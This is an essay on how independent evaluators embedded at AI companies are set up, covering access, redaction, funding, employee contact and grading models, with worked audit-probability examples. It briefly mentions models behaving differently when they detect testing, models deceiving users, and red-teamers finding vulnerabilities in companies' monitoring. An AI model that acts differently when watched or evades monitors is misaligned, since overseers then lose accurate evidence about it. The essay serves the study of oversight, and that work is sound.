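| What the company provides | No reward that depends on the findings | Equipment, workspace and free use of models, but no money | Tools and computing power | Devices, workspace and computing power, but no money |
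| What the evaluator may see | Whatever senior staff doing similar work can see | Employee-like access, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Scope | Any reasonable method, without retaliation | Safety commitments, incidents and training, under Amodei's pledge | Four agreed questions about subversion | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
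| Limits on publication | A time-limited redaction process, for a few listed reasons | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| How it ends | Funding that would survive an unflattering report | Ongoing, but voluntary for Anthropic | After four months | After six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |

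In every case the company chose its own evaluator. Firms in Gujarat's old audit system also chose their own auditors, and the reformers ended that practice first. The signatories of the Forum's letter want evaluators to be independent, but they leave the choice of evaluator to the companies.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The announcement has no rule about who may end the pilot early.

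METR's work at OpenAI looks more open-ended. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI picked the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The two also plan a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

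Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make training safer, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such a large offer suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but an evaluator that might receive a similar offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

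Critics told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

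### Why evaluators want to be inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It gives three reasons why such tests miss important risks. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release. Many risks depend on company procedures that an evaluator can't learn about from the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to an alarm. Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

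This argument concerns finding faults, while most criticism of embedded evaluators concerns reporting them. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality covers both: it is the chance of finding a fault multiplied by the chance of reporting it. If an outside tester finds 30% of serious faults and reports 95% of those, its audit quality is 28.5%. If an embedded evaluator finds 60% but reports only 70% of those because it needs the company's goodwill to stay, its audit quality is 42%. With these numbers, the embedded evaluator is the better choice unless its reporting rate falls below 47.5%.

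So an evaluator can lose some independence by working inside the company and still be more useful to the public. But nobody has measured either factor for these arrangements, and the reporting rate may fall over time as evaluators and staff get to know each other.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written in September after Amodei's pledge, makes the most hostile case against embedding METR. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because it is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

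Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free model use, which the companies would otherwise sell. Gyges says METR also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that the money came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but concedes that this can't be proved.

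METR does more to limit these conflicts than Gyges's account suggests. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, and its policy is to disclose any conflict it can't remove. It also has many other donors and, according to its *Updates*, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no single $10 million grant is likely to decide whether it survives. The social ties are harder to deal with. The state bank examiners whom Agarwal and colleagues studied seem to have been lenient partly out of sympathy, which a conflict-of-interest policy wouldn't have changed.

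Gyges also complains that METR has only about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic employs thousands. This difference matters less for common faults. Six people can read a few hundred transcripts, and a random sample of that size will usually reveal a common fault, however many transcripts the company produces. But they can't follow the decisions of dozens of teams at once, and they would need a vastly larger sample to find a fault that occurs once in a million runs.

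Gyges's last objection is that METR can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it to, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Expelling METR would do Anthropic some harm, because people would suspect that it had something to hide. Suppose a damaging report would do a company 10 units of harm and openly expelling the evaluator would do 6. The company would rather expel the evaluator than let it publish. If the report would do only 4 units of harm, the company would let it go ahead. An evaluator that understands this may soften its worst findings to keep its place, even if the company never threatens it.

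A company that can leave an evaluation without anyone knowing loses almost nothing by doing so. METR accepted this risk in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the report itself, an improvement on some earlier deals.

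METR also acknowledges there that its need for good relationships affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. It still stands by its conclusions.

Leaving out a weak unflattering claim is good practice if an evaluator treats weak flattering claims the same way. Suppose METR had ten weakly supported claims, five flattering to the company and five unflattering, and dropped four of the unflattering ones but only one of the flattering ones. Each omission would be defensible by itself, but together they would make the company look better than the evidence warrants. METR's account doesn't include a count of the dropped claims of each kind. Future evaluators could keep one and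 let somebody outside the project review it.

METR has published plenty of unfavorable findings about the companies that host it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support this. One METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, and they also found vulnerabilities. These cases count against the claim that METR exists only for show. But we can't tell from them how often METR held back, and findings that help a company fix its security are probably easier to publish than findings that suggest it should stop training a model.

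### When the public can see the verdict but not the evidence

The first big test of the new access came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

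METR had the right to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This improves on silent redaction because readers know how much of the argument is missing. Still, the redactions turn hard information into soft information, since readers can't check the evidence themselves and have to trust METR. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who knows that METR is honest may wonder whether other experts would interpret it the same way.

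Redaction may also skew the published evidence, even if the company applies its rule in good faith. Suppose evaluators collect ten pieces of evidence about how much AI has sped up research. Five suggest a small effect and would be of little use to rivals. The other five suggest a large effect because they describe methods that work very well. A company that removes only what would help its rivals will remove mostly the second group, and the published evidence will make progress look slower than the evaluators found it to be.

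The rule on internal-only models in Transluce's agreement could have a similar effect. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released, but it can publish results only about released models. If the internal model deceived its users and the released one didn't, the public would read only about the released one. OpenAI's safety committee would see both sets of results, so the finding could still have consequences inside the company.

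Companies may also want time before publication. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have a chance to fix what assessors find before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so when the finding is that a model is unsafe to use inside the company, because the people who might object would learn of it only afterwards. The Forum's signatories want the redaction process to have a time limit and to protect only a few critical interests, such as privacy and security.

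### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees often know about undocumented faults. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. At OpenAI, Apollo Research may talk to staff the company has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can also ask to speak to other employees.

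Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish something merely because an employee said it. OpenAI must formally attest to the information, or Apollo Research must establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. A refusal will be hard to interpret if OpenAI often refuses for ordinary reasons.

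These rules followed a dispute over how staff should talk to evaluators. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

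The three researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. Other employees don't know exactly what was forbidden either, and they have seen three colleagues lose their jobs.

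A small drop in employees' willingness to talk can greatly reduce an evaluator's chance of learning about a fault. Suppose 20 employees know about a fault, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, independently of the others. The evaluator then has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If the evaluator may speak freely with only five of them, that chance falls to 41%. If those five are also nervous, and each has only a 2% chance of mentioning the fault, it falls to about 10%. The evaluator might then report in good faith that no employee had raised a concern.

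Formally approved channels could help here, since employees who use them can later prove that the company allowed the conversation. Some former OpenAI safety researchers nevertheless consider the new programme's conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz. The Forum's letter asks for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, but its protection from retaliation covers the evaluators and doesn't mention the employees who talk to them.

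### Payment and compulsory audits

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard better than Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

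Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has a further interest in the result because it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and it could lose some of that work if leading models were found to be unsafe.

An evaluator that refuses payment and lives on donations can grow only as fast as its donors allow, and people may then question the donors, as Gyges's complaint shows. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as in established industries. A fee does less harm if it is fixed in advance and the payer can't choose or dismiss the evaluator. The central pool in Gujarat worked this way.

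In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, based on deep access to non-public information. They propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for an auditor that asks for less, and experiments with forms of payment that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check.

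Standard terms would address one weakness of the 2026 arrangements, in which each evaluator negotiated its own terms. Suppose that, of three equally skilled evaluators, one asks for all internal messages, another for a selection, and the third for none. A developer that prefers privacy will choose the third, without considering which evaluator is more lenient. If all three had to require the same access, the developer could not get more privacy by choosing one over another.

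So far, developers have taken part in outside evaluations voluntarily. Illinois will make audits mandatory for some of them under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

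Gyges's objection about revocable access rested on a developer's option to have no auditor. A legal duty removes that option, but the developer may still be able to find a more agreeable auditor. Publicly traded US companies have had to be audited for decades, and their auditors still have a reason to please them. The effect in Illinois will therefore depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, how easily a developer can replace them, and how much they can see.

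### An independent evaluator with the company's judge

An embedded evaluator may be managerially and financially independent of an AI company, with its own board, its own donors and a contract that protects its conclusions, but still lack technical independence because it uses the company's model to examine the evidence. A team of six can't read all the transcripts from a large training run, so it will probably have a language model search them. It may choose the company's own model for confidentiality, because sending the transcripts to a rival's model would take them off the premises.

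Suppose a run produced 100,000 transcripts, of which 200 contain serious misbehaviour. The company's model flags 1,000 transcripts for the evaluators, including 120 of the 200. It misses the other 80 because it has the same habits as the model under evaluation. The evaluators read every flagged transcript, confirm the 120 cases and publish them without interference. They still miss 40% of the misbehaviour, despite doing their job perfectly.

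Better contract terms would not help with the other 80 cases. If the evaluators also read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, they would have about a 55% chance of seeing at least one. If a second model searched the transcripts and recognised half of the cases, it would find 40. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could do this on the company's own computers, so no data would leave the company, although the model may have learned some of the same habits from shared public data.

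Evaluators disclose much more about money than about which models they use to grade results. METR says AI companies give it free tokens (the units in which they sell model use), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Its funding statement discusses the tokens in terms of financial independence and doesn't specify which models grade which results. Transluce says it can bring some of its own tools and tests to the OpenAI pilot and will document its working conditions under a standard published by the Forum. Goodfire will use its own software to examine the inside of OpenAI's models, which at least gives it evidence that doesn't depend on another model's assessment of a transcript.

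The Forum's five conditions cover ownership, payment, access and openness about methods. None mentions where an evaluator's models come from, though an evaluator fully open about its methods would have to disclose this.

A useful disclosure could be short. The evaluator would list every model that searched or graded the evidence, who built each one, and what share of the transcripts people read without a model selecting them. It would also report how many known faults each model missed, including faults that the company's own models had made. Readers could then tell whether "we found no sign of deception" means that people read a random sample or that one of the company's models checked another and flagged nothing.
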